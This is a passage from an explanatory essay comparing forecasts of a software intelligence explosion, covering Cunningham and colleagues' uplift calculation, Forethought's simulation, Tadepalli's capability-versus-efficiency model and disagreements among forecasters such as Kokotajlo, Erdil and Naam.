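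### Fifteen percent per point

Cunningham and colleagues test whether AI research meets the condition today by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Judging by past models, one more point takes about 15% more effective compute. If training compute is fixed, all of that has to come from better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so making algorithms 15% more efficient takes about 15% more research effort. The loop can sustain itself if a model that is one point better increases the company's research effort by at least that 15%.

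So far, the uplift from AI has grown by an estimated 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any uplift. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 4x. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4 by 16 points gives about 9% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and say the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. It also comes from people using Mythos Preview, while the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8. Changing one assumption at a time shows how little it takes to alter the answer:

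| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| The uplift applies only to labour, which supplies half of research effort | 15% | 4% |
| The uplift is 10, as Cotra estimates | 15% | 14% |
| All of the fourfold uplift came with the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |
| Algorithms become 10 times as efficient each year | 7% | 9% |

The timing of the uplift matters because the condition depends on the effect of the next point, while 9% is the average effect over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a test of research decisions in which Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. They therefore don't rule out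 self-sustaining acceleration soon.

Tenfold yearly progress in algorithms is also a published estimate, at the high end of those the paper collects. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that coding agents' share of its research compute had grown 100-fold in six months.

The paper proposes that AI companies publish three kinds of data: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide R&D spending among people, data, experiments and running AI for research, and how much AI contributes, such as its share of technical advances. Companies could also run randomised trials that give some researchers better models. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but directly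 relevant to whether a company could benefit from more AI labour without more chips.

### Forethought's simulation

Forethought starts from the point at which AI has taken over all AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher. Each is as able as the person it replaces and thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. Its compute stays fixed. The simulation draws its inputs at random from these ranges:

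| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speedup in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings in pace per doubling of parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that a 900-fold increase in labour would give a median speedup of only 8 times, because extra researchers duplicate each other's work and compete for chips. A simple formula that allows for both effects gives 15 times, and surveys of researchers imply 10 to 28. They chose a lower figure partly because earlier AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

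The median return of 1.2 comes from adjusting an estimate for computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of research labour. Davidson and Houlden double that to 2.8, because a company can also use the efficiency to train more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements after training. They then lower it to 3 because research compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer discover algorithms that work only on ever larger hardware, and to 1.2 because the easy improvements would be running out by 2030. Without the two upward adjustments, the same proportional reductions would leave the return at about 0.4, and progress would slow from the start.

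Even with r at 1.2 and the other inputs at their medians, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last, so the pace would take 20 doublings to double. Davidson assumes five in his note on retraining. The simulation would take even longer than 20, because it lowers r as software approaches its limits. At the median inputs, most of the extra speed therefore comes from the first eightfold jump. The large explosions come from runs with a bigger jump or higher returns.

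The distance to those limits is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first AI able to do all the research would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime. They then guess how much more efficient an ideal learner could be than the brain, which spends much of its time on irrelevant experience and can't directly share what it knows with other brains. Together, these two assumptions imply that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion.

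The simulation produces these probabilities:

| Amount of AI progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so making three years of AI progress in one year would require six years' worth of software progress. They have little confidence in the exact numbers, but they conclude more broadly that AI could easily progress three times as fast as today over a year, and possibly ten times, but not thirty times without a fundamentally new approach.

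These results depend heavily on how labour and compute combine. The simulation sets σ at 1, so progress stops only when software reaches its limits. With σ below 1, fixed compute could stop the explosion much earlier, even if the first speedup was just as large. The estimates could also be too low, since the simulation leaves out all hardware growth.

### Tasks that only people can do

Forethought's model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this would let enough first-year computer science students do better research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how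 much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute.

People do the remaining tasks, whose share shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. As in the weak-link model, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only up to a ceiling. If people still have to do 10% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times what they could produce without AI, at Tadepalli's central value of σ = 0.61. Each time that share halves, the ceiling rises about sixfold.

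For an explosion, how quickly the human share of research shrinks matters more than whether it ever disappears. Newman's ten awkward activities put a fixed limit on the speed of research because AI never gets better at them. If AI instead keeps taking over half of the remaining human tasks, the limit keeps rising, and progress in the model can accelerate forever even if research is never fully automated.

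Greater capability alone isn't enough, however. If AI can do more tasks but is no cheaper to run, the company must spread the same amount of AI labour across more tasks. Efficiency gains increase the supply of AI labour, much as adding researchers would. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires returns above 1 on both capability and efficiency, and that a very high return on either can't make up for a low return on the other.

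For efficiency, he divides its growth rate (0.92 a year in logarithms) by that of research labour (0.86), which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete half the time, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, based on how human completion times vary across 96 METR tasks. These figures give a return of 3.45.

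| | Efficiency | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate of the return | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Share of simulations above one | 56% | 85% |

Both returns exceed one in 49% of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect how widely published estimates differ. He puts more weight on the finding that efficiency has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. At the central estimate, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

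The capability result depends on whether METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and scorable results, resemble AI research. If the length of task AI can handle grew only a quarter as fast in messy research, the return would fall from 3.45 to about 0.86 and human tasks would become the bottleneck. Tadepalli's model also assumes AI can automate any task whose length it can handle, but judgement might stay hard even on short tasks.

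The model leaves out compute for experiments, so 49% is how often an explosion happens when chips limit only the number of AI researchers. If labour has only a third of the weight in research, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, an efficiency return of 1.07 would fall well below one. The model also underestimates the chance of an explosion in one respect, because it counts an AI's ability to choose experiments better than any person only as greater efficiency on one task.

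### Disagreements about bottlenecks

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for an explosion in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers soon after automating AI research, possibly around 2027. They might then fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a roughly 100,000-fold efficiency gain, into a year or less. Software accounts for about half of recent AI progress in Forethought's simulation, so this would equal roughly five years of overall progress. That falls between the outcomes that have 60% and 20% probabilities in the simulation.

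Aschenbrenner expected the hardest part of a researcher's job to delay full automation by perhaps a year or two, and limited compute to slow progress after that. But he thought automated researchers could still make progress ten times as fast by using their chips well. Whether a huge research workforce could achieve this depends largely on σ. If σ is about 0.7, as in manufacturing, and the weights are equal, a tenfold speedup is impossible.

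Dwarkesh Patel long doubted that AI could improve quickly without more compute and more data from human experts, as he said in the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* episode. By November 2026, however, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's success in mathematics did much to change his mind, but it is better evidence about how much of the research AI can do than about how much compute the research needs.

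Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, disagree about how much data and compute would limit AI that improves AI. In a podcast episode introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%. Erdil puts it at 10% to 20%. He says they differ mainly in how much they believe in a feedback loop that runs for many orders of magnitude on a fixed pool of chips and real-world data, and he doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in one. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as AI's need for large amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once progress accelerates.

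Erdil mainly doubts how far an explosion would go, so evidence of a large first speedup needn't change his mind. A company could make progress ten times as fast for a few months and still run short of chips or data before AI surpassed every expert. Early measurements would then look the same whether Erdil or Kokotajlo was right.

### Disagreements about other things

Even if no input ever ran short, forecasters would still disagree about diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and admits that he could be underestimating AI, as other forecasters have. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) summarises Naam's argument: each gain in AI capability should speed up research by less than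 the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and compute.

In all the models in this debate, ideas get harder to find. The models differ on whether AI can supply extra research effort faster than the difficulty grows. Smith also reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found AI progress accelerating while each unit of progress became more expensive. Both can happen at once if spending rises fast enough. Their result makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't rule out AI providing the necessary effort more cheaply than people.

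Much of Naam's disagreement with more optimistic forecasters is about how much AI helps today. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean a gain of only 1.5% to 3% per point, or an uplift of 1.3 to 1.6 over the 16 points. That is close to the low estimate from Kwa's colleague Rush and far below Cotra's estimate of 10. Better measurements of researchers' productivity could narrow this gap, but they would not answer the questions about chips.

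Curves fitted to past progress also mostly cover a period when AI contributed little to its own development, so they will show a weak feedback loop even if the loop has recently become strong. They can't show how the elasticity will change as AI takes over new tasks. The same uncertainty weakens the case for acceleration, since Cotra's high uplift doesn't show that the next gain in capability will help as much as the last. Naam's argument that there was no sign of acceleration is now weaker, because it came out before METR reported that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Google DeepMind's steady progress is better evidence for his view.

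The last disagreement is about when AI will take over the research. Kokotajlo thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and expects a large acceleration after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects AI to beat any game on the video game store Steam by the end of 2027, and to control robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

A single probability of an explosion before 2029 combines the timing of automated research with the strength of the feedback loop. Someone who gives an 80% chance of automated research by then and a 25% chance that it leads to an explosion arrives at 20%. Someone who gives a 25% chance of automation and an 80% chance of an explosion afterwards also arrives at 20%. If AI took over all the research at a leading company in 2027, the first person's forecast would rise to 25% and the second person's to 80%.
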